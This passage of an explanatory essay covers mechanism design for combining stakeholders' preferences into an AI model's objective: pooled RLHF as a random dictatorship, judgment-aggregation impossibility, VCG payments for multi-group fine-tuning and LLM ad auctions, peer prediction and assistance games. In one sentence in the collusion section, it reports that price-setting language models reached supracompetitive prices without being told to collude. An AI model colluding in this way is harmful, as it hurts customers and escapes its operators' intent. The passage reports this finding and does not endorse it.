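When the margin is 60 points, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, so a randomly drawn person picks the minority's answer a fifth of the time. If every query mattered equally, the share of welfare lost would be 100% minus the average margin, or 34% for kidneys and 59% for trolley problems. The actual losses are smaller because the queries with the most at stake also had larger majorities.

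Wojtowicz and colleagues partly attribute the limited losses to the kind of disagreement they found. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature was good or bad and differed over how much it mattered. However, the random draw lost more on food than on language model answers, where people often also disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. People who agree on that can still vote differently. The developer, the users and the regulator all like both helpfulness and safety, yet they split on both queries. The majority margin predicts the losses better than this kind of agreement does.

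These results are moderately encouraging for kidneys and language models, but much less so for trolley problems, where the fitted weights were only ten points more accurate than a coin flip. They also did worse than always predicting 50% when scored by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Adding squared features to the weighted sum improved predictions on both measures only for kidneys, and even there the extra terms hardly changed the results.

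The evidence is less informative about intense minorities. The Bradley–Terry model measures strength of preference by consistency, so it can't distinguish someone who desperately needs an answer from someone who is merely decisive, and the wheelchair user's 150 would be hard to detect. The comparison also omits majority voting on each query, which did three times as well as the random draw in the chatbot example. Since nobody in the simulations lied, the figures measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule but not the damage the rule might prevent.

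When the simulated choices were nearly deterministic, the random draw spread utility more evenly between people than pooled RLHF or the welfare-maximising model in all four datasets. Under all three methods, some of the Community Alignment annotators still ended up worse off than with a coin flip.

### When pooled RLHF is truthful

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled labels, as in ordinary RLHF, has the same impact as drawing a labeler for each query and copying that labeler's choice, provided the mix of queries is the same in training and in use. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, the procedure is voting by issues and therefore strategyproof. If every labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, it is a random dictatorship.

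This is compatible with the finding that RLHF is manipulable, because the two results define an honest label differently. For Kleine Buening and colleagues, even honest labelers sometimes pick the answer they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They chose this definition so that correcting one's own random errors would not count as manipulation. Under it, a labeler can exaggerate a preference by picking the preferred answer more consistently.

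In the chatbot example, honest users pick their preferred answer 73% of the time on each query. If the developer and the regulator also label honestly, the resulting model gives a full answer to query 1 in 66.4% of cases. If the users instead always pick the answer they prefer, that rate rises to 75.4% and their utility rises from 0.16 to 0.25. If the developer and the regulator also always pick the answer they prefer, the full-answer rate falls to 66.7%, the same as in the random dictatorship.

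At any finite level of precision, every labeler whose labels count can gain by exaggerating, and exaggerating more always gains a little more. But the gain shrinks quickly as honest labels become more decisive. If all three stakeholders' choices reflected weights five times as large, honest users would pick their preferred answer 99.3% of the time. Removing the remaining errors would then move the model by only 0.2 percentage points.

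Real labels are not that precise. In the kidney data, people gave different answers to 6.9% of the comparisons they saw more than once. Still, the best misreport here is mild. Labelers gain by always choosing the option they prefer, which many people would call answering carefully.

That reassurance depends on the model giving each answer with the probability it learned. Many developers instead train the model to strongly favor the highest-scoring answer. Labelers can then gain by ranking a strong rival lower than they think it deserves, as in the Borda example, even if all their labels are deterministic. Unlike pooled RLHF, the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed to be manipulable estimate each labeler's utilities separately and then choose the best policy for the group.

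In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is not yet a major problem for chatbots but will matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions. They also warn that the guarantees are exact only if developers keep the model's features fixed and train a linear layer on top, and are approximate if training changes the features.

### When the answers have to fit together

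Voting query by query assumes that any combination of answers is acceptable. An objective often has parts that constrain each other, and separate votes can then produce a result that makes no sense. Suppose the three stakeholders vote on principles for a chatbot:

| | It should explain anything a public library would stock | A public library would stock guides to lock-picking | It should explain lock-picking |
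|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator | No | Yes | No |
| *Majority* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |

Each stakeholder is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two statements and rejects what follows from them. A choice among three whole objectives can fail in a similar way. In an example from Nehring and Puppe, three people each want a different option, so a majority votes against each option and none remains.

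Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the problem is general and also affects numerical judgments. In one of their examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

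Their theorem applies whenever three or more issues are linked so that judgments on them can clash as a group even though any smaller selection of those judgments is consistent. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

1. It accepts every combination of consistent individual reports.
2. Its result is always consistent.
3. It treats all people alike.
4. When the group splits between two positions, it does not favour one of them for its content.
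5. Nobody can ever move the result on any issue towards their own view by misreporting.

Dietrich and List first prove that the fifth condition forces the rule to decide each issue only from the reports on that issue, because otherwise someone could gain on one issue by lying about another. The condition also requires the result to stay the same when one more person adopts it as their own view, a requirement that averaging violates. Dietrich and List then prove that rules with these two properties cannot meet the other four conditions when the issues are linked.

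Dividing 100 points among three goals is a linked problem of this kind, which is why separate medians can fail to add up to 100. Independent Markets always reaches 100 and is strategyproof under summed distance. This is consistent with the theorem because the fifth condition is stricter, forbidding any gain on a single goal even if the liar loses as much on the other goals. The developer made such a gain when it doubled its request for privacy to bring safety down to the level it wanted. The theorem therefore matters most for an organisation that cares about one goal far more than the rest, such as a regulator responsible only for safety.

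One way to avoid this problem is to vote only on basic statements, called premises, and derive the rest. If the stakeholders vote on the first two principles, the chatbot has to explain lock-picking, although two of the three don't want it to. The users could prevent this by voting against the first principle, even though they accept it. Dietrich and List point out that such a rule is strategyproof only for judgments on the premises, and that the result depends on which statements count as premises. Whoever chooses the premises therefore has considerable power over the objective.

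Another option is to restrict which reports the rule accepts. With an odd number of people, the medians are consistent if we can line people up so that the reports on each issue only rise or only fall along the line. In the running example, the order developer, users, regulator works for helpfulness (60, 40, 10) and safety (20, 20, 60), but not for privacy (20, 40, 30). If the users wanted (50, 25, 25) instead, the order would work for all three issues, and the medians would be 50, 25 and 25. A designer cannot count on reports fitting this pattern, and rejecting those that don't would push people to misreport.

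A random dictatorship avoids inconsistency in a different way. The theorem covers only rules without chance, and decisions are consistent if one randomly drawn person makes them all. This advantage disappears if a new person is drawn for each issue, since the draws could select the developer's view on the first principle, the regulator's on the second and the users' on the third. In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, everyone values drawing one person for all issues and drawing a new person for each issue equally. People who want a chatbot to treat similar requests alike would not, and because their preferences are not separable, voting for the answer they prefer on each query may no longer be their best strategy.

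## Charging stakeholders for their influence

In the city-guide example, a majority vote rejected step-free routes because 99 people valued them at −1 each, even though a wheelchair user valued them at 150. A rule that adds up reported values would count the 150, but then anybody could claim to value something that much. If people have to pay when their reports change the outcome, false claims become expensive, and the rule can take account of how much people care.

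### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

The standard way to set the charge is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each stakeholder $i$ reports a value $v_i(x)$, in money, for every possible objective $x$. The mechanism selects the objective $x^*$ with the highest total and charges each stakeholder the loss that its presence causes the others:

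$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had without stakeholder $i$, and the second is what they get now. Suppose the choice is between two policies, P and Q:

| | Value of P | Value of Q | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Users | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Regulator | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| *Total* | *15* | *17* | *4* |

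Q wins. Without the users, P would have won by 12 to 9, so the users pay 3, the amount the developer and the regulator together lose when Q wins. Without the regulator, P would have won by 13 to 12, so the regulator pays 1. The developer pays nothing because Q would have won without it.

The developer prefers P and can get it by claiming to value it at 13, so that P wins by 18 to 17. But the other two stakeholders then get 5 from P instead of 13 from Q, so the developer pays the difference, 8. Its true value for P is 10, so it ends up with 10 − 8 = 2. It would have had 4 if it had reported honestly.

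A stakeholder can never gain by lying, whatever the others report. Its net benefit after payment is its own value for the chosen objective plus the others' reported values, minus a term that it cannot affect. It therefore wants the objective with the highest total of its true value and the others' reported values, and the mechanism selects that objective if the stakeholder tells the truth. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when people may hold any preferences over outcomes. Here an outcome includes the payments, and the mechanism relies on the assumption that everyone would rather pay less.

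The best-known special case is an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If one bidder values an item at 10 and the next at 7, the winner pays 7, the value the other bidder loses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the same formula is also used to train teams of AI agents, rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the team.

### Fine-tuning on several groups' reward models

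Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply VCG to the case of a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm, in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The reward models have a fixed scale (for example, the best answer always scores 1), so a group cannot gain influence by multiplying its scores by ten. The number of members serves as an influence weight that the group reports itself.

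If group $i$ has $w_i$ members and each of them gets an average reward of $v_i(\theta)$ from the answers of model $\theta$, training maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\theta_0$. A group then pays the most that the rest of this objective could have reached without it, minus what the rest reaches now. The rest includes the penalty, so a group also pays for pulling the model away from where it started.

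Suppose a model can give a careful answer or a joking one and initially gives each half the time. Group A has two members, who score the careful answer at 1 and the joking one at 0.5. Group B has one member, who scores them at 0 and 1. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a weight of 1), the two groups cancel out if both are honest. Group A can pretend to see no merit in jokes:

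| Group A's scores for the two answers | Careful answers | Value to group A | Payment | Left for group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 1.50 | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| 1 and 0 (false) | 73% | 1.73 | 0.46 | 1.27 |

Without the payment, group A would have gained 0.23 by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that, whatever the others report, such a lie benefits any group that gives every answer a positive score and does not score them all equally. With the payment, no group can gain by misreporting its scores or its size. The rules for point splits could not stop groups from gaining by misreporting their influence weights.

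For the common penalties, any other payment that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. The method requires an objective that is a sum, so it can't prevent misreporting under the Nash product or MaxMin-RLHF. If errors in the process change a reward model's scores by at most $\varepsilon$, a group with $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying about its scores.

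The main practical difficulty is that the company has to train one extra model per group to find out how well the others could have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final model with versions saved during its training, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra training runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative payments.

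They tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted humour. In the other, one group cared about the faithfulness of summaries and the other about their overall quality. The simulated groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 each, or 7 and 3. A group could lie by multiplying its reported size, or by shifting its reported rewards away from the other group's. Both lies produced a model the group preferred, but in every case they raised its payment by more than it gained.

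The first result is more informative because it shows that simple lies work on real reward models. The second was guaranteed because the researchers chose the best model from a small fixed set, where the proof applies exactly. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether real groups would understand the payment well enough to be honest.

Later work has mostly changed the setting. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) designed a truthful method for labelers who report probabilities instead of choosing one answer. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) deals with parties that train a model jointly and can exaggerate the changes they ask for. It calculates payments from differences between the parties' model parameters, which avoids the extra training runs and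 the central collector. These payments limit the gain from lying but don't remove it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts labelers' influence weights over time instead of using payments, because settling accounts with a phone user after every question costs too much.

### When stakeholders can only compare

VCG requires each person to state a money value for every possible outcome, which few people could do. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) let people compare outcomes in pairs instead. The planner chooses the most informative pairs, estimates each person's costs from the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, and then runs VCG on the estimates.

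Truthfulness then holds up to the learning error. With $K$ comparisons per person and costs that depend on $d$ features, nobody can gain more by lying than about

$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

leaving out constants and smaller factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$. An honest person can lose at most the same amount by taking part. To halve this limit, the planner has to ask four times as many questions.

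Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market in which a grid operator pays households to shift their consumption. After 1,000 comparisons per household, a household that overstated its costs could gain up to $0.22 if the operator paid each household what it appeared to ask for, but only $0.03 under VCG. Few people would answer 1,000 comparisons, and with 100, the theoretical limit on the gain would be about three times as high as with 1,000.

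The method also assumes that the planner knows how consistently each person chooses. Otherwise, people who choose more consistently would appear to have more at stake, and VCG would set their payments as if they did.

### Auctions over what a model writes

Payment is most natural where people already pay for influence, as in advertising. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, imagine an airline and a resort that share one advertisement for Hawaii. Each has its own language model and submits a bid. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by drawing from a probability distribution. The auction combines the advertisers' distributions $p_i$ in proportion to their bids $b_i$:

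$$q = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Suppose the resort always wants the next word to be "stay", the airline always wants "fly", and they bid 3 and 1. The auction selects "stay" 75% of the time. To set the price, it keeps the random draw fixed and finds the lowest bid at which the resort would still have gotten "stay". If that bid is 1.5, the resort pays 1.5. If the draw produces "fly", the resort pays nothing. On average, it pays about 0.64 per word.

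Such a price exists only if a higher bid always moves the distribution towards what the bidder wants. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, another common way to combine models, does not guarantee this. If two advertisers both want a word to appear half the time but disagree about the rest, equal bids can make it appear 56% of the time, whereas it would appear half the time if only one of them bid.

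Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers may choose their bids but do not misrepresent their language models. Without this assumption, the auction has the same weakness as averaged point splits. Suppose two advertisers bid equally, and one wants a word to appear 60% of the time while the other wants 20%. The word appears 40% of the time. If the first advertiser submits a model that always writes the word, it gets its 60% but pays twice as much. With its true model, it could only approach 60% by bidding ever larger amounts.

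In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) remove this assumption with MOSAIC, an auction over whole replies. A model writes candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The auction then draws one at random, favouring replies with a high total reported value and those that a reference model, representing the user's interests, would be likely to write.

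MOSAIC does not use VCG because VCG requires finding the best possible outcome, and nobody can search through all the replies a model might write. An incomplete search can make lying profitable. If the search in the earlier example missed Q unless somebody valued it at 10 or more, honest users would get P, worth 3 to them. If they instead claimed to value Q at 10, the search would find it, and they would be left with 8 − 3 = 5 after paying. MOSAIC's payments are calculated for the draw it actually makes from its candidates, so honesty is optimal even when those candidates are poor. In the example with the careful and joking answers, it would charge group A the same 0.12 on average.

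For advertisements in AI-generated answers, *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to VCG, combined with an imperfect search for the best answer. The search can be imperfect because a bidder can gain only a limited amount by lying if the result is close to the best one. In 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each, 20 candidate answers were enough to come close to the theoretical optimum, provided the model writing them had a short description of each advertiser.

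### Paying for honest answers

The organiser can also pay the people who answer. If nobody can check their answers, the organiser can pay each person according to how well their answer predicts someone else's, a method called peer prediction.

Suppose labelers judge an answer as good or bad. The organiser knows that when one labeler finds an answer good, another does too 80% of the time, and that when one finds it bad, another finds it good only 30% of the time. The organiser therefore treats a report of "good" as a forecast of 80% and a report of "bad" as a forecast of 30%. It pays one point minus the squared error of that forecast when it sees another labeler's report. If the other labelers are honest, the average payments are:

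| True opinion | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Bad | 0.54 | 0.79 |

Honesty pays 0.25 more in both cases. But if everybody says "good" without reading the answers, each gets 0.96. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) warns that such uninformative agreements can attract people more than honesty does. Even part of the group can profit from such an agreement, a problem that *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies. With the payments above, 43 of 100 labelers would be enough to make it profitable for them.

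*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a newer payment scheme for pairwise comparisons like those in RLHF. Each participant receives a bonus for agreeing with one peer and a penalty for agreeing with another. Participants earn more when they all report honestly than when they all follow any other shared strategy.

The organiser needs to know the 80% and the 30% in advance, at least in the simplest version. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced, avoids this by asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer then earns

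$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40% of people say that privacy matters most to them and the average prediction was 25%, that answer earns $\ln 1.6$, or 0.47. The formula rewards answers that are surprisingly common, so people in a minority have no reason to hide their view.

Stakeholders benefit from answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who cares most about privacy will usually think this view is more common than other people do. They therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, which would make their honest answer surprisingly common.

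Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. Without incentives, participants claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items. When they earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised, the figure rose to 42%. In the groups where the top third of participants by truth-serum score won $25, the figure was 14%, with or without the 10 cents.

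The researchers had deliberately made honesty worth more than lying. Claiming to recognise everything would have brought participants about $4.17 extra, while a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33. A company that expects to gain millions from a model's objective could gain far more by lying than a reward of that size would offset. In the peer-prediction example, if a point is worth a dollar, a labeler does better by lying if they value the false report's effect on the model at more than 25 cents.

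Larger payments reduce this problem but don't remove it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study experts who forecast an event and also care about the decision that follows, such as a climate scientist with ties to a company that builds flood barriers. They prove that if the decision depends on the forecasts at all, no finite budget can guarantee that it is undistorted. The distortion can be at least proportional to the experts' stakes divided by the budget. They knew of no peer-prediction method that handles such stakes.

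An organiser could try to cancel an expert's stake in the decision with a payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes one that compensates the expert for whatever they lose by forecasting honestly. It cancels the stake exactly only if the organiser knows how much the expert values each decision, which is what an organiser asking about priorities is trying to find out. VCG handles this better because stakeholders report the stake itself and are charged accordingly.

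Peer prediction is therefore more useful with paid labelers who don't care how the model turns out but might answer carelessly. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that its usual guarantees assume people value every extra point equally, which fails under a prize for the top third like Weaver and Prelec's. They offer a method without this weakness for questions with two possible answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, don't pay users. They show them answers from a stronger and a weaker model and discard the judgments of those who seem to choose at random. Users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style might have their judgments discarded too.

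### Wealth, regulators and values without a price

The obvious objection to charging for influence is that it favours the rich. Dütting and colleagues note that their auction weights participants by their bids, whereas rules for combining budget proposals weight everyone equally. VCG has the same problem. The wheelchair user would get the step-free routes but would have to pay 99, the total loss to everybody else. In the choice between P and Q, the users cannot get Q for less than 3, whatever they report, so if they had only 2 to spend, they would have to let P win.

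An organiser can correct for this by giving poorer stakeholders more weight, and honesty is still the best strategy if the organiser adjusts the payments too. If the users' values count double, Q wins by 25 to 18 and the users pay 1.5, which they can afford. But somebody has to decide who deserves the extra weight. Another option is to give everyone the same number of points to bid with. Points deter lying only if people can use them in later decisions, because otherwise they lose nothing by spending them all.

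Some stakeholders cannot bid at all. A regulator would be spending public money to influence a company it supervises, perhaps by paying that same company. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical even for labelers. A regulator that doesn't bid is still affected by the result. In the example, if the regulator stayed out, P would win and the regulator would get 2, compared with the 4 it keeps after bidding and paying. Soumalias and colleagues likewise observe that advertisers can be worse off than if the auction had never taken place.

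MOSAIC suggests a way to include a party that cannot pay. Its reference model represents the user without bidding, and advertisers pay more the further they move a reply from what that model would produce. A regulator's requirements could similarly enter an objective as a fixed term that others must pay to override, or as a limit that no bid can override. However, these payments would not give the regulator an incentive to report its requirements honestly.

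People may also object to putting a price on some values. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never help a stalker may consider no price high enough to make up for it, and may find being asked to name one offensive. Others, like many of the raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied, have no stable answer, so their bids would be arbitrary even if honest.

When economists ask people what they would pay for public goods such as clean air, the answers tend to be biased. Weaver and Prelec found, however, that the truth serum eliminated the usual bias in judgments about contributing to a public good. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from careless or insincere answers, which incentives can improve. The finding does not resolve the objection of people who refuse on principle to name a price.

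### Collusion and the money left over

VCG protects against a stakeholder who misreports alone, but not against several who misreport together. Suppose the developer values P at 30 instead of 10. If everyone reports honestly, P wins by 35 to 17. If the users and the regulator each claim to value Q at 40, Q wins by 84 to 35, and the total true value falls from 35 to 17. Nobody pays anything, because Q would still have won if either the users or the regulator had been left out. A single company could do the same by reporting through two registered subsidiaries.

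Collusion between independent parties requires trust. If the users break the agreement and report their true values, Q still wins and they still pay nothing, but the regulator has to pay 21 for a policy that is worth only 3 more to it than P. The users would neither gain nor lose by doing this, so a group that meets regularly could probably keep such an agreement. Bidders may not even need an agreement. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models that set prices have reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

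VCG payments generally do not balance, as Landolt and colleagues acknowledge, so the organiser must decide who gets the money. In the original example, the users and the regulator pay 4 between them. If the organiser shares this equally among the three stakeholders, the developer gets 1.33 and has a new reason to lie. If it claims to value P at 11, Q still wins, but the users' payment rises to 4 and the regulator's to 2, so the developer's share grows to 2. If the developer organises the process itself and keeps all the money, the same lie earns it 6 instead of 4. Economists have designed mechanisms whose payments do balance, but these do not guarantee that honesty is best whatever the others report.

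The safest choice is to give the money to an outsider with no say in the decision, but the payments can then exceed the benefit of using the mechanism. Q is worth 17 to the three stakeholders, but after paying 4 they keep only 13, less than the 15 they would have had from P without payments. A majority vote, which is also strategyproof when there are only two policies, would have chosen Q without charging anyone. Charging is worthwhile when one side cares much more than the other. If the developer values P at 30, a majority vote still chooses Q, for a total of 17. With honest reports, VCG chooses P, the developer pays 8, and the three stakeholders keep 27.

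## Inferring priorities from people's own work

Payments make a false report costly, but some stakeholders cannot pay and others refuse to name a price. A machine can discourage lying without payments by inferring people's priorities from work they do for their own benefit, because anyone who wants to mislead it then has to do some of that work badly.

### One person and one machine

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to infer this from what the person does. Older methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assume that people act as they would if no machine were learning from them.

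In one example, a person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the machine initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the person did that, the machine would infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

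The person is teaching when they depart from their own best action in this way, and it helps because both players want the same result. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people do teach like this. Participants acted differently when showing a task than when doing it, and standard algorithms learned more from the actions meant to show the task.

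### Several people and one machine

An assistant that serves only one person can harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants in small grid worlds and found that helping the user reduced a bystander's control over events in 27% to 96% of the worlds.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the game to several people with different rewards. Each person gives one demonstration, and the machine acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. If people care only about what the machine does, a demonstration works as a ballot, so Gibbard's theorem for procedures with chance applies and only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are strategyproof.

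A lie that benefits the demonstrator is also easy to compute. One common method makes the machine's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations on certain features, such as time spent in each area. Suppose two people each demonstrate a 40-step route, and the first spends 10 steps in a particular area. If the second wants the machine to spend 20 steps there, they can demonstrate 30, which brings the average to 20. The same exaggeration works when a rule averages point splits. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best feasible lie of this kind in polynomial time.

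Whether a person gains by misleading depends on what the other person wants. An earlier version of the work, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), simulated two people on a 5 × 6 grid with three features. The second person liked the first two features almost equally. An honest route served them best when the first person cared only about the first feature, but a misleading route was better when the first person cared only about the third feature.

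### Letting people keep what they earn

The proposed way out has three steps. People first work for their own benefit and keep the reward, then the machine infers their preferences from that work, and finally it acts to raise the sum of their payoffs. Person $i$'s total payoff is

$$\beta R_i(\text{own work}) + R_i(\text{machine's action}),$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of the person's own work relative to the machine's. Fickinger and colleagues call the arrangement *collegial* if people earn a large enough share of the reward themselves.

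Suppose that everyone takes one action and that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. Anyone who does not choose a best action for themselves loses at least $\beta$. No change in the machine's action can be worth more than $M$ to them. If

$$\beta > M,$$

a misleading action therefore never pays, whatever rule the machine follows and whatever the others do. For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition is $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next-best one.

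For example, three teams each spend a day on project A, B or C. The machine then works on the project that most teams chose, or on C if there is a three-way tie. The first team values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, so $M$ is 10. The second team works on B and the third on C.

| Importance of own work ($\beta$) | First team works on A (honest) | First team works on B (misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 + 0 = **20** | 18 + 9 = **27** |
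| 12 | 120 + 0 = **120** | 108 + 9 = **117** |

In this case the team breaks even at $\beta = 9$, just below the guaranteed threshold.

The published condition needs two qualifications. It limits the reward from one action, so if the machine acts for many steps, $M$ must cover all of its actions. Also, a person with two equally good options can choose between them strategically without losing anything.

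Below the threshold, consequences can still reduce lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider a plurality vote among three people with three options, where ties are broken at random and each person's utilities add up to 1. If votes have no direct consequences, a person could gain by lying for a third of all possible utilities. If people's own actions matter as much as the machine's, the share falls to a ninth. For example, someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 might face two others who vote for the second and third options. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while switching to the second option guarantees 0.4. When the person's own action also counts, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

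The earlier version examines how long people should work before the machine takes over. If a person's best option is worth 0.5 and the next best 0.4, they lose at least 0.1 in each round they spend misleading the machine. When the machine acts only once, misleading it in more than five rounds is never worthwhile. If the machine uses each person's most frequent choice, a person has to mislead it in at least half the rounds to change that choice, so lying is not worthwhile when there are more than ten rounds.

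In the later grid simulation, one person was always honest and the other became honest once $\beta$ exceeded 100, a change that also raised social welfare significantly. This threshold does not mean that the second person's own work had to be worth 100 times the machine's, because the researchers simplified the calculation by replacing the reward from the machine's route with a squared distance between features, which is in different units.

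### Honest work reveals favourites, not compromises

Even if everyone is honest, the machine may not learn enough to maximise welfare. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, in which the machine carries out a person's chosen action only if it has not already carried out that action for them. To keep earning, people have to move on to their next most preferred action. An action gets one point if someone chooses it first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. At the end, the machine picks an action at random half the time and otherwise draws one in proportion to its points.

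With $m$ actions, the best possible welfare is at most about $\sqrt{m\log m}$ times what this mechanism achieves, leaving out constants. For 100 actions, that factor is about 21, which is better than the 100 for picking an action at random but still a weak guarantee. Drawing an action by points amounts to picking a random person and then one of their choices, with higher-ranked choices more likely. Gibbard's theorem already allows such a rule, so people's own work is useful here mainly because it gives them a reason to reveal a full ranking.

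### When the machine does most of the work

The office-supplies example is far from collegial, because the person makes two items and the machine makes 90 or 100. Someone who values paperclips at 0.6 and staples at 0.4 loses only 0.4 by making two staples instead of two paperclips, but 90 paperclips from the machine are worth 18 more to them than 90 staples. If several people shared this machine, losing 0.4 would hardly deter anyone from giving a misleading demonstration.

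The same problem arises when a machine works for a long time after learning. In the example above, ten rounds of people's own work were enough to protect one machine action, but protecting 1,000 actions would take 10,000 rounds. A company that trains a model on a few weeks of staff behaviour and then uses it for years would be well below the threshold.

Some assistants do leave people with much of the work. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In tests with a simulated player, the pair completed about 80% of the goal, and the assistant built about a third of that. But there was only one player, with no reason to mislead the assistant. A more capable assistant would also presumably do a larger share of the work, so the condition becomes harder to meet as assistants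 become more useful.

### Organisations that can afford a false signal

Stakeholders also differ in how much sending a false signal hurts them. A company might run an unprofitable service for a year if influencing the objective were worth far more to it than the loss, while a users' group could not afford to do the same. The machine would then infer the group's true priorities but be misled about the company's.

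Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model each person as having a natural level of some behaviour and an ability to distort it. Suppose the developer's natural emphasis on helpfulness is 60, and it can add up to 40 points in proportion to how strongly the machine responds to behaviour. The developer then shows 100 if the machine responds at full strength and 80 if it responds at half strength. A regulator with a natural level of 10 and no ability to distort shows 10 in both cases.

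Frankel and Kartik prove that a designer who wants accurate estimates should commit to responding less strongly to the data than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, a designer who repeatedly refits the rule to new data settles on a response of 0.7, although 0.6 would be more accurate overall. At 0.6, people distort the data less, so a response of 0.75 would appear justified, but the designer has to stay at 0.6. A weaker response also gives less weight to honest differences between stakeholders.

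Sending a false signal can be more wasteful than making a VCG payment, because the payment goes to someone else, while a day spent on the wrong project may benefit nobody.

Consequences can also discourage honest behaviour. In 2016, pranksters needed less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. But an employee would face the same consequences for any unpopular opinion, whether or not it was sincere. Consequences encourage honesty only if they fall on people for acting against their own preferences.

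### Constraints that look like preferences

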